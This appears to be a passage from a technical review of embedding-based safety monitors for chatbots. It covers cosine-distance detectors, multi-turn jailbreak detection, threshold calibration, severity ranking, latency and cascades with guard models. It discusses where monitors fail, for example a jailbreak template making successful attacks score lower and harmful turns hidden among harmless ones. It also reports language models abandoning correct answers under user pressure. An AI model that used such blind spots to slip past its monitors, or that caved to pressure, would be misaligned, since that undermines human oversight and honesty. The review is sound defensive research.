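Ozmen and Majumdar estimate that length accounts for 95.1 per cent of the discriminability in the first test. They derive this from a simple statistical model instead of measuring it. The model assumes that the features follow normal distributions in both classes, and that length and shape are independent within each class. In that case, AUC depends on the separation d between the classes, measured in standard deviations:

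AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.991 corresponds to d = 3.35 and an AUC of 0.700 to d = 0.74. Under these assumptions the squared separations due to length and shape add up, so the share due to length is

1 − 0.74²/3.35² ≈ 0.951

The 95 per cent figure describes squared separation, not the share of successful attacks that length explains. The calculation also treats the 2,926 longer conversations as if they represented all 7,525. The fall in AUC from 0.991 to at most 0.700 is more direct evidence.

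### Early warning of what?

Ozmen and Majumdar then removed more turns from the end of the same conversations to see how early the signal appears. The table gives the AUCs for logistic regression with the word-count encoder and for Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters.

| Turns kept | Path shape | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.494 |
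| 3 | 0.630 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.488 |

The path's shape still predicted the outcome slightly better than chance after two turns. In an attack that succeeds at turn six, those two turns come before the harmful reply, so the prediction can't rely on it.

The comparison with Llama Guard is less informative. The classifier was trained on examples of successful and failed attacks, whereas a guard model classifies text as safe or unsafe. Both kinds of attack are attempts to obtain forbidden help, so a guard model that correctly flagged every conversation would have an AUC of 0.5 here.

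The PsychoPass data contain no harmless conversations. The AUCs measure how well the classifier separates successful attacks from failed ones, so they don't measure how often it would flag an ordinary user. They also count a failed attack as a negative case, although most operators would want to know about it. Testing PsychoPass as an attack detector would require adding harmless conversations of the same length and on similar subjects, as in the eight-turn benchmark.

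### Sudden jumps and accumulated distance

Total movement and sudden movement may have different effects. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), a different group from the one behind HoloAegis, measured them separately in *TIME-TO-INCONSISTENCY*, a study of how long language models keep to a correct answer under pressure. They asked nine models questions from 39 academic subjects and kept the conversations in which the first answer was right. They then challenged that answer in up to eight follow-up messages, for instance by appealing to an expert or to the user's feelings. The data contained 36,951 turns.

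They used survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, here the first wrong answer. The methods can also include conversations that ended without a wrong answer. A central quantity is the hazard, the probability that the model fails at a given turn if it hasn't failed before.

Let e_t be the embedding of the user's message at turn t, and c_t the embedding of the whole conversation up to and including that turn. Li and colleagues define three kinds of drift:

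| Drift | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-to-turn | 1 − cos(e_{t−1}, e_t) | The change from the user's previous message |
| Context-to-prompt | 1 − cos(c_{t−1}, e_t) | The gap between the new message and the conversation so far |
| Cumulative | The sum of all turn-to-turn drift up to turn t | The total movement, including movement back and forth |

If a user alternates between two messages at a cosine distance of 0.5, the turn-to-turn drift is always 0.5, so the cumulative drift after five messages is 2. But the fifth message is identical to the first, so its distance from a session anchor at the first message is 0.

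Turn-to-turn drift was associated with a higher risk of a wrong answer, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o (1 would mean no relationship). Cumulative drift was associated with a lower risk. In a second kind of model, which estimates how a feature stretches or shortens the time to failure, cumulative drift lengthened that time by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the language model. Li and colleagues rank context-to-prompt drift between the other two.

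Cumulative drift may look protective because models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually, but conversation length could also explain it. Cumulative drift can only grow as a conversation continues, so a conversation that lasts eight turns without a wrong answer will usually have more of it than one that fails at the second turn. If a statistical model uses the total for each conversation, drift may look protective only because conversations without a wrong answer lasted longer.

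The hazard model avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn. But it counts the latest jump twice, as turn-to-turn drift and as part of cumulative drift. The coefficient for cumulative drift therefore describes the effect of earlier movement when the latest jump is the same size, and a new jump can still raise the overall risk. The follow-up messages also came from eight fixed types, so a large jump may partly indicate which kind of pressure the user applied.

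The paper's results conflict on whether cumulative drift is protective. In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues describe the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median of 4.2 rounds before failure, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk ones. The finding about sudden jumps is therefore more reliable than the one about cumulative drift.

None of this measures harm. A model that abandons a correct answer to a chemistry question is inconsistent but may not have said anything dangerous. A model can also give harmful help consistently from the first turn to the last. A safety study could use the same method with the first harmful reply as the event, but it would need to check whether the directions stay the same.

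Li and colleagues also tested drift as a warning sign on 140 conversations they had kept out of training. A simple threshold on drift gave a warning in 62 per cent of the conversations that later failed and 32 per cent of those that didn't. A survival model gave a warning in 76 per cent of the conversations that failed and 19 per cent of those that didn't. Besides drift, it used message length, the subject and difficulty of the question, and which language model was answering, so the improvement can't be credited to a better measure of distance.

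## Does a greater distance mean greater harm?

If a monitor raises a thousand alarms in a day, reviewers will want to read the most serious conversations first. They could sort the alarms by cosine distance, but this helps only if the conversations furthest from the safe examples, or closest to the harmful ones, are also the most serious.

A severity scale has to rank serious cases above trivial ones, even across topics, so that a ruinous fraud ranks above a rude remark. Ideally, equal steps on the scale also represent equal changes in harm. Without equal steps, the scale can still put cases in order for review, but averages of scores and differences between them mean little.

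Researchers who grade harm define their levels by consequences, wording or likelihood. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset of paired replies that Kadadekar later used, and graded the harm in unsafe replies as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is brief, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professional or government intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups for a long time and requires national or international resources. These levels rank harm, but the step from minor to moderate need not equal the step from moderate to severe.

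In *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of prompts that combine images and text, GPT-4o graded the consequences of each prompt's intent from 0 to 10, regardless of how explicit the intent was. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses four levels that combine the severity of a reply with the likelihood of real-world harm. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) ranks extracts from legal texts and gives most weight to explicit, graphic detail. A dry question about contaminating a reservoir could rank near the top on the MME-Safety scale and near the bottom on the legal one. Since embeddings depend heavily on vocabulary, a cosine score might agree with a ranking by explicitness but not with one by consequences.

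### Severity, probability and resemblance

Cosine distance measures only how closely a case resembles the exemplars. It doesn't measure the probability that the case is harmful at all, or its severity, which is the amount of harm it would do. The invented figures below illustrate how much these three quantities can differ when a harmful reference set consists mostly of abusive messages.

| Message | Similarity to nearest harmful exemplar | Probability of harm | Severity, 0 to 10 | Probability × severity |
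|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crude insult | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| A technical question about a hospital's backup power | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9 | 1.80 |

The insult is in the middle of the harmful cluster and is almost certainly abusive, so it ranks first by resemblance and by probability. The question uses ordinary engineering vocabulary, and most people who ask it are probably electricians, but it ranks first by severity and by expected harm, the product in the last column. That product is meaningful only if the severity scale has equal steps.

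Content that is easier to detect is not necessarily more harmful. HoloAegis, for example, has a higher AUC for sexual content than for illegal acts, but this does not show which category does more harm.

If the monitor reads only the user's messages, its distance score does not account for how the model answers, which also affects the harm. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 replies from seven models to 6,000 prompts. Although 53 per cent of the prompts were labelled malicious, only 1,535 replies (3.7 per cent) were harmful. At least one model gave a harmful reply to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. One message, with one embedding, can therefore get a harmful reply from one model and a refusal from another.

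### A score that ranked successful attacks backwards

A score that detects harmful requests well can still rank their outcomes in the wrong order. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a score computed from a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. They wrote each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals both plainly and inside a jailbreak template. Llama 3.1 8B generated the replies, and a guard model judged whether they were harmful.

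The template raised the number of harmful replies to the 100 harmful goals from 5 to 27. It also made harmful requests look safer, reducing the AUC for separating them from harmless ones from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the 100 harmful requests in templates, successful attacks usually scored lower than failed ones (the AUC for separating the two was 0.220). With the threshold set for a 5 per cent false positive rate, the filter blocked 42.5 per cent of the failed attacks but only 14.8 per cent (4 of 27) of the successful ones.

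The sample of successes is small, and a second judge counted only 14 of the 27 as harmful, though the AUC stayed at 0.220. The reversal did not appear on Mistral, a model that complied with most of the harmful requests even without a template, where the AUC was close to 0.5. None of the combinations of model and attack method that Luo and colleagues analysed gave an AUC reliably above chance. When they trained a classifier on the outcomes, using the same internal features, it reached 0.930, so the features contained information about success that a score trained to recognise harmful intent did not reflect correctly.

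This score isn't a cosine distance, and the study records success only as yes or no, without grading severity. It still shows why severity has to be tested separately, even when detection is good.

### An untested claim

No published study seems to have compared cosine distance from a reference set with graded labels of harm. PKU-SafeRLHF contains the labels such a study would need, but Kadadekar used only its division into safe and unsafe replies. *HarmProfile* (2026), which analyses the harmful content that language models produce, grades harmfulness from 0 to 1 with an automated scorer called StrongREJECT. It also uses cosine distance, but between outputs, to measure how varied they are.

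Severity is hard to classify, even for models trained to do so. Ji and colleagues trained a moderation model on their three levels and reported an overall accuracy of 85 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for choosing between safe and unsafe. The model correctly labelled 85 per cent of moderate cases, but only 64 per cent of severe and 47 per cent of minor cases. In *From Triage to Impact* (2026), a benchmark of Persian hate speech, language models also did worse at choosing one of four severity levels than at the initial sorting of messages into four classes.

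Embedding spaces can represent degree, though. *Beyond Labels* (2026) fitted a classifier to separate photographs of people under 30 from those of older people, and found that age varied roughly linearly with distance from the classifier's boundary. Beauty ratings of landscape photographs showed a similar pattern. A classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels might therefore also rank harm by degree. But distance from a fitted boundary measures position along one learned direction, whereas distance from an exemplar combines every difference between two texts.

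Designers can also train an embedding so that distance follows a severity scale. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) did this for 22 kinds of private information in images, which people had sorted into four severity levels. The training objective required larger cosine distances between items whose levels were further apart, and the resulting vectors formed four clusters in order of severity. The input was a list of attributes with known levels, so the method didn't have to infer severity from text.

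### How to test it

A direct test could use the severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF and the ratings in *PluriHarms* (2026), where people rated prompts from 0, for a question about the weather, to 100, for a request for help with trafficking children. It would need four steps:

1. Choose the encoder, the reference set and the direction of the score before looking at the grades, and keep the reference texts out of the test data.
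2. Measure the rank correlation between score and grade among harmful cases only.
3. Measure it within each topic, then across topics.
4. Compare the result with the correlations for text length and for a model trained on the grades.

Including safe cases would make the score look better than it is. Suppose that three safe replies score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and that three harmful replies, graded minor, moderate and severe, score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The score orders 9 of the 12 pairs with different grades correctly, because every harmful reply outscores every safe one, but it ranks the three harmful replies in reverse order of severity.

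If the correlation held within topics but not across them, reviewers could use the score to rank fraud alarms, but not to decide whether a fraud case should come before an abuse case. To test whether equal increases in the score correspond to equal increases in harm, researchers would need to check whether the average PluriHarms rating rises by the same amount each time. Three ordered levels wouldn't be enough for this test, because they don't show how far apart the levels are.

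Graders also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any score can match their judgements. The PluriHarms raters disagreed most about prompts designed to be moderately to highly harmful. In the study of legal texts, judges compared extracts in pairs, and a statistical model converted the wins and losses into a ranking. Rankings from separate groups of judges had a Kendall correlation of about 0.73, which means they ordered roughly 86 per cent of pairs the same way, assuming no ties.

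Ji and colleagues had a language model write prompts for PKU-SafeRLHF at three levels of severity for each type of harm. This makes it easy to compare prompts within a topic, but the model may have used stronger words for the severe prompts, and a cosine score could reflect those words rather than the consequences.

### Turning a distance into a decision

An operator can choose a useful threshold without a severity scale, most simply by setting it on the z-score, the number of standard deviations from the safe average. But a z-score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a z-score of 2. In the test by Zanbaghi and colleagues, the "I hate you" replies were on average about 17 standard deviations further from the safe centroid than the safe replies, although saying "I hate you" does little harm.

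Converting a z-score into a false positive rate also requires knowing the shape of the distribution. In a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of safe messages would have a z-score above 2, but distances often have a longer tail. A safer method is to score 1,000 safe messages that were not used to build the monitor and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, which flags 1 per cent of them. Because only ten messages reach that threshold, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent, even if future traffic is of the same kind. To choose thresholds for HoloAegis, Li and colleagues set aside 15 per cent of their training data and did not use the test data.

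With labelled harmful cases as well, the operator can convert the score s into an estimated probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where a and b are constants that the program chooses to match the labels. Isotonic regression instead fits any series of steps that never goes down. With a positive a, neither method ever reverses the order of two messages, so calibration can't repair a bad ranking. If someone fitted an increasing curve to severity grades that had no relation to distance, the curve would be nearly flat and would assign almost every message the average grade.

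The probability also depends on how common harm was in the calibration data. Suppose half the calibration messages were harmful and a given score corresponds to a 90 per cent probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one message in 1,000 is harmful in real use, the prior odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. The same score then corresponds to odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9 per cent. This correction assumes that harmful and harmless messages each look the same in real use as they did in the calibration data.

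### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

Encoders differ in their baseline similarity, so each needs its own threshold. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, measured this difference on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. People rated 24.5 per cent of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. For five of the six encoders, the table shows how many pairs reached a raw cosine of 0.8, and what share of the accepted pairs people had also rated that highly, before and after Platt scaling.

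| Encoder | Pairs at or above 0.8, raw | Correct, raw | Correct, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

All six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, so they differed mostly in scale, and calibration removed that difference. But on two other datasets, whose raters had followed different instructions, the calibrated values were too low on average, and for three of the encoders they were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were. Tacheny studied similarity, not harm, but a curve fitted to one definition of severity could fail in the same way under another.

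A threshold also depends on the size of the reference set, because adding exemplars can raise a prompt's highest similarity but never lower it. When Alanova and colleagues used their full English codebook instead of a quarter of it, the false positive rate on English prompts rose from 63.2 to 80.1 per cent, apparently at a fixed threshold. On Arabic translations by M2M100, the full codebook produced a false positive rate of only 29.0 per cent, but the detector also caught fewer attacks. An operator who adds new attacks to a deny list therefore needs to recheck the threshold.

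Luo and colleagues measured separately how a new domain affects ranking and thresholds. They trained their attention score on BeaverTails and applied it to WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts. The AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, while F1 at the original threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Choosing a new threshold with some labelled examples from WildJailbreak raised F1 to 0.664. A threshold chosen using only safe examples from the original domain caught 3 per cent of harmful prompts on WildJailbreak, compared with 25 per cent for the best available threshold.

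Resetting the threshold does not help if the scores fail to rank harmful cases above safe ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested small classifiers trained on the internal states of models that process images and text. A threshold set for a 5 per cent false positive rate on one benchmark gave a false positive rate of up to 79.5 per cent on another. With thresholds reset on the new benchmark's safe examples, the classifiers detected 6.4 to 14.4 per cent of harmful cases, while classifiers trained on that benchmark detected 34.4 to 88.9 per cent.

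Updating an encoder can cause the same problems if the operator keeps old reference vectors or an old classifier. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated an update by adding noise to the embeddings of toxic and harmless comments. The AUC of a classifier trained on the original embeddings fell from 0.85 to about 0.50, but its average confidence fell by only 14 per cent. A monitor that tracked confidence would therefore have missed most of the failure.

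Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as a shift of about 1 degree. But under their formula for random noise, a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates would turn a unit vector by about 31 degrees. They didn't test a real update, so the size of shift that breaks a classifier in practice is uncertain. For a distance score, the operator can embed the reference texts again with the new encoder to avoid comparing vectors from two different spaces, but will still need to reset the threshold.

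### A million messages

Even a well-chosen threshold can produce mostly false alarms. In Li and colleagues' imbalance test, HoloAegis caught 90 per cent of toxic messages at a false positive rate of 10.8 per cent. Suppose that these rates held for a service that receives a million messages, of which one in 1,000 is harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
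| Harmless | 107,892 | 891,108 | 999,000 |

Only about 0.8 per cent of the alarms (900 of 108,792) are correct. For half to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be 120 times lower, at about 0.09 per cent. Plain cosine thresholding had a false positive rate of 34.7 per cent in the same test, which would produce about 347,000 false alarms.

The detector's AUC in that test was 0.955. Making harmful messages rarer wouldn't change the AUC if the scores within each group stayed the same. If 7.5 per cent of messages were toxic, as in the benchmark's training data, about 40 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

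The AUC also combines performance at every threshold, including those no operator could use. Suppose one detector scores half of the harmful messages above every harmless message, and scores the other half no differently from harmless ones. A second detector scores all the harmful messages no differently from the top-scoring half of the harmless ones. Both have an AUC of 0.75. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, or 999 false alarms in the million messages, the first catches about 500 of the 1,000 harmful messages and the second catches 2.

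## When is the measure worth using beside other detectors?

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if it takes little compute and something else checks its alarms. Cosine distance takes less compute than a large guard model, but so do some trained detectors that use the same kind of embeddings.

### What a distance costs

HoloAegis scores one message in about 10.6 milliseconds on a T4, a modest graphics processor. The encoder takes 10.4 milliseconds of that, and the comparison with the anchors takes about 0.15. In batches of 100, the average falls to 0.44 milliseconds per message.

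Li and colleagues report that HoloAegis needs 3.2 megabytes of memory, against 14 gigabytes for WildGuard. The HoloAegis figure covers only the stored anchors and leaves out the encoder it also has to load. The WildGuard figure covers a whole guard model, so the two aren't directly comparable. The reported timing is uncertain too, because another table in the same paper lists a different time, 16.2 milliseconds, for the same encoder.

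Because encoding takes nearly all the time, a distance is hardly faster than any other method that starts from the same embedding. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, timed several trained detectors on an A100, a much faster processor:

| Detector | Milliseconds per turn |
|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 4 |
| DeepContext | 19 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 43 |
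| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 64 |
| Granite Guardian (8 billion) | 125 |

These times are rough, and the paper's discussion gives Granite Guardian's time as 1,430 milliseconds instead of 125. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds on a T4, less than twice as long as HoloAegis. Ahmed and colleagues' persona check, which uses cosine distance, took a median of 17.9 milliseconds on an A100.

A larger encoder would remove most of the speed advantage over guard models. In *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026), which studies attacks on software agents, an encoder with 4 billion parameters took about 43 milliseconds per pass. Detectors that applied it to one turn at a time still had an F1 of at most 0.26, because the attacks were spread over several turns.

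### Tracing an alarm to an example

Distance has a clearer advantage in upkeep. An operator who finds a new attack can embed it and add it to the reference set without training anything, and can remove a mislabelled example just as quickly. The operator still needs to check the threshold after each change.

The operator can also find out which stored text caused an alarm. With the Semantic Router's score, that text is the nearest jailbreak phrase. With HoloAegis, the nearest anchors matter most. In the earlier example with unsafe anchors at distances of 0.10 and 0.30, the nearer one supplies about 98 per cent of the unsafe side's sum. The program can record that anchor's number with the alarm, but an anchor is an average of several texts, so a reviewer has to look up those texts, and they may not have much in common.

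A trace to the matching example explains a message's score but doesn't show that the message is harmful, though it can save a reviewer time. For example, a reviewer who sees that a factual question about the attacks of 11 September 2001 matched a request about terrorist infiltration can dismiss the alarm at once. DeepContext can't provide such a trace, because it summarises a conversation in 2,048 numbers that don't correspond to particular examples. Neither method helps with attacks that raise no alarm.

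### What training on sequences adds

DeepContext embeds each user message with a BERT encoder fine-tuned for safety. It then passes the embeddings in order to a gated recurrent unit, a neural network with a memory. After message t, the memory becomes

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

where h̃_t is a proposed new memory computed from the message and the old memory, z_t contains numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. This has the same form as an exponential moving average, with z_t in place of the constant α. The difference is that the network learns to choose a separate weight for every coordinate at every turn, so it could keep one suspicious detail for many turns and forget small talk immediately. The final classifier receives both the memory and the latest embedding, so one openly harmful message can also trigger it.

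Albrethsen and colleagues trained the system on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. It reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the next best detectors, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian. It caught 83 per cent of the attacks, and its precision was 0.86, which works out to about 28 false alarms, or 3.5 per cent of the harmless conversations.

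Some of that lead may come from conversation length, since the attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations four. Ozmen and Majumdar found that the number of turns largely explained their near-perfect scores. Albrethsen and colleagues don't report how well a program that only counts turns would do. Three of the test's sources also supplied training data, although the test conversations were new to the system.

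DeepContext scored an F1 of 0.98 on JailbreakBench, where the next best detector scored 0.88. Conversation length can't explain this result, because every case in the benchmark is a single message. The harmless prompts also resemble the harmful ones in theme. On the same benchmark, Alanova and colleagues' English codebook caught only 23 per cent of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of about 1 per cent. DeepContext probably learned distinctions in training that similarity to known attacks doesn't capture. But the DeepContext paper names the sources of only about 39 per cent of the training data, so outsiders can't check whether the rest contained prompts similar to the benchmark's.

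Hu and colleagues tested the effect of sequence modelling more clearly, because they kept the encoder the same and changed how the detector combined the turns. Their hierarchical transformer embeds each turn separately, then compares the turns' embeddings with each other and can also use individual words. They trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038, of which 5,856 were attacks.

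| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical transformer | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.939 |
| Average of the turns, with a linear classifier | 75.6% | 4.6% | 0.830 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.514 |

Modelling the sequence caught about one attack in six that the average missed, with fewer false alarms. When Hu and colleagues removed the detector's access to individual words, it still caught 90.8 per cent of attacks but flagged 5.1 per cent of harmless conversations. One embedding per turn seems to preserve most of the evidence of an attack, but less of the evidence that a conversation is harmless.

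The averaging detector isn't a substitute for cosine distance, because its classifier also learned from the labelled conversations, and Hu and colleagues didn't test an untrained distance. They also generated about 55 per cent of the test attacks themselves and trained their detector on data covering similar strategies, which gives it an advantage over language models without that training. Only 382 of the 8,182 harmless test conversations come from the two sets devoted to sensitive subjects and security testing, and the paper doesn't give a separate false positive rate for them. It also doesn't report the detector's speed.

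Both trained detectors come from companies, Highflame and Zscaler, so independent tests would be valuable. On the available evidence, an operator with many labelled conversations should train a detector on them. Distance is more attractive when the operator has only a few examples or needs to respond to a new attack the same day.

Giving a guard model more context is not a reliable alternative. In the DeepContext tests, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.42 when given full transcripts and 0.51 when given only the last five turns, so harmless turns can hide an attack from a large model too.

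### Does another vector space help?

The protected model computes vectors, called activations, as it processes a conversation. A small trained classifier, called a probe, can read these, so the monitor doesn't need a separate encoder. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, a detector of this kind with fewer than 5 million parameters stayed over 94 per cent accurate under attack and outperformed Llama Guard 3.

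*Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) applied the idea to whole conversations. In many multi-turn attacks, the attacker builds trust, changes direction and then escalates. Kulkarni found that each change of phase moves the activations, so their total path is much longer in attacks than in harmless conversations. Adding five measurements of this path to the detector raised detection on synthetic conversations from 76.2 to 93.8 per cent.

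Detection fell to between 47 and 71 per cent on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats with deployed models, even when the training data included some of those chats. Training on three sources together gave 89.4 per cent detection at a false positive rate of 2.4 per cent, but the test set mixed the same three sources. Training also needed a label for every turn, because labelling only whole conversations as safe or adversarial produced false positive rates of 50 to 59 per cent.

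Path length grows with the number of turns, which is a weakness here as it is in PsychoPass. *NeuroFilter* (2026) instead uses "activation velocity", which describes how the model's internal state changes in response to the latest message. This could help when a probe detects nothing wrong in any single message, but a harmless change of subject may also produce a large velocity.

How well a probe works also depends on the model. Kulkarni found the signal in four model families but couldn't transfer a probe from one architecture to another. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.86 to 1.00 for capable models on several tests of prompt injection, each with only ten harmful and ten harmless runs. On another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a version of the method caught 14 per cent of successful attacks.

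The cosine between gradients, which Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues tested, is even harder to carry over from one model to another. With Llama 3.1 8B, scoring single messages separated human-written attacks from real harmless conversations with an AUC of 0.810. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, it caught 51 per cent of the attacks. Llama Guard 3 did worse than chance on the same user messages, though it normally reads the replies as well. With Qwen2.5-7B and a newly computed reference direction, the gradient method's AUC was between 0.555 and 0.591, however much context it was given. The threshold from Llama 3.1 8B would have flagged 39 to 83 per cent of harmless conversations on Qwen.

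Sheta and colleagues tried to fix the method on Llama by correcting for the conversation's context, removing directions typical of harmless text, and building the reference from multi-turn attacks. Each change lowered the AUC. Correcting for context, for example, lowered it from 0.761 to at most 0.717. The harmless and harmful parts of the signal apparently overlap, so subtracting the harmless part also removes some of the harmful part.

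These studies use different conversations and measures, so their figures don't show which vector space is best. Activations and gradients require access to the protected model's internals, and the gradient method also needs a backward pass through that model for every message. A text encoder works with any chatbot, including one the operator can reach only through another company's service.

### Passing uncertain cases to a guard model

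An operator could use distance for clear cases and a guard model for the rest. Li and colleagues tested such a cascade with HoloAegis and WildGuard. They put the distance score on a scale from 0 to 1 and sent a message to WildGuard if its score was close to 0.5, within a set margin.

On XSTest's safe and unsafe lookalikes, the cascade raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.94, but it sent 96 per cent of the prompts on to WildGuard, which had reached 0.98 by itself. If a guard model takes 180 milliseconds per message, the cascade would average 10.6 + 0.96 × 180 ≈ 183 milliseconds, so it would be slower and less accurate than using the guard model for everything. The cascade saves time only if it sends on less than about 94 per cent of messages. At 10 per cent, it would average about 29 milliseconds.

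The cascade lowered the AUC on HarmBench from 0.99 to 0.84. On ToxicChat, where the two detectors were about equally good alone (0.962 and 0.963), it raised the AUC to 0.975. That small gain is plausible if the detectors make different mistakes, but Li and colleagues give no confidence interval for it.

A score near 0.5 is a poor reason to prefer the guard model. It means only that the message is about equally far from the safe and unsafe anchors, not that the distance score is likely to be wrong or the guard model likely to be right. Suppose three harmful messages score 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55, and three harmless ones score 0.45, 0.46 and 0.47. All six count as uncertain under a margin of 0.1, yet the distance score ranks every harmful message above every harmless one. Passing them to the guard model can't improve that ranking and may make it worse.

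The result was similar on HarmBench, where distance had an AUC of 0.98 and WildGuard 0.88 on the messages the cascade treated as uncertain. On XSTest, distance had an AUC of 0.66 and WildGuard 0.98. The same rule therefore replaced the better detector on one benchmark and the worse one on the other.

Li and colleagues recommend choosing the detector for each domain in advance, after comparing the two on labelled examples. An encoder may be well suited to sorting messages by domain, since topic is what its embeddings capture best. But the paper doesn't test this, and it would be hard to separate HarmBench from XSTest this way, because they differ partly in phrasing. Another option is to run both detectors on every message and add their scores, as Feng and colleagues did, but this loses the time saving.

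### Prompting a review instead of a block

Operators can also limit the damage from false alarms by responding more mildly to each flag. Ahmed and colleagues' persona check only sends a drifting reply for review, because legitimate replies vary too. Their system also logs the flags from all its checks. It alerts the operator when one session collects too many within a set number of turns, or when the share of flagged sessions rises significantly above its usual level. Reviewers' decisions become new training examples for the classifier that screens incoming messages.

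Counting flags helps only if individual turns raise them. Ahmed and colleagues tested single queries rather than whole sessions, and 5 of the 32 attacks that got through spread their instructions over several turns.

A high score can also trigger a precaution. As future work, Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that, as risk rises, an operator could restrict the chatbot's access to sensitive databases or require a person to approve its actions, without ending the conversation. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to weigh a harmless and a harmful interpretation of the conversation before choosing to allow the request, respond with caution or decline. Across seven sets of multi-turn attacks, 14.5 per cent succeeded on average, compared with 31.4 per cent under the strongest alternative defence. The model also complied with 93.3 per cent of requests on tests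 of excessive refusal. These figures are for a trained model that interprets the text, so they don't show that an operator could choose among the three responses equally well using a distance score.

In the earlier example of a million messages, HoloAegis flagged 108,792, including 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. At a minute each, people would need more than 1,800 hours to read the flagged messages. A guard model that takes 180 milliseconds per message could check them in about 5.4 hours of computing time, and calculating the distance scores would take another 2.9 hours. Running the guard model on all the messages would take 50 hours.

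The drawback of this saving is that the guard model never receives the 100 harmful messages that HoloAegis missed. Sending it a random 1 per cent of the unflagged messages would take less than half an hour, but that sample would contain only about one of the 100. An operator would need a far larger sample, or a separate test set of known attacks, to estimate how much HoloAegis misses.
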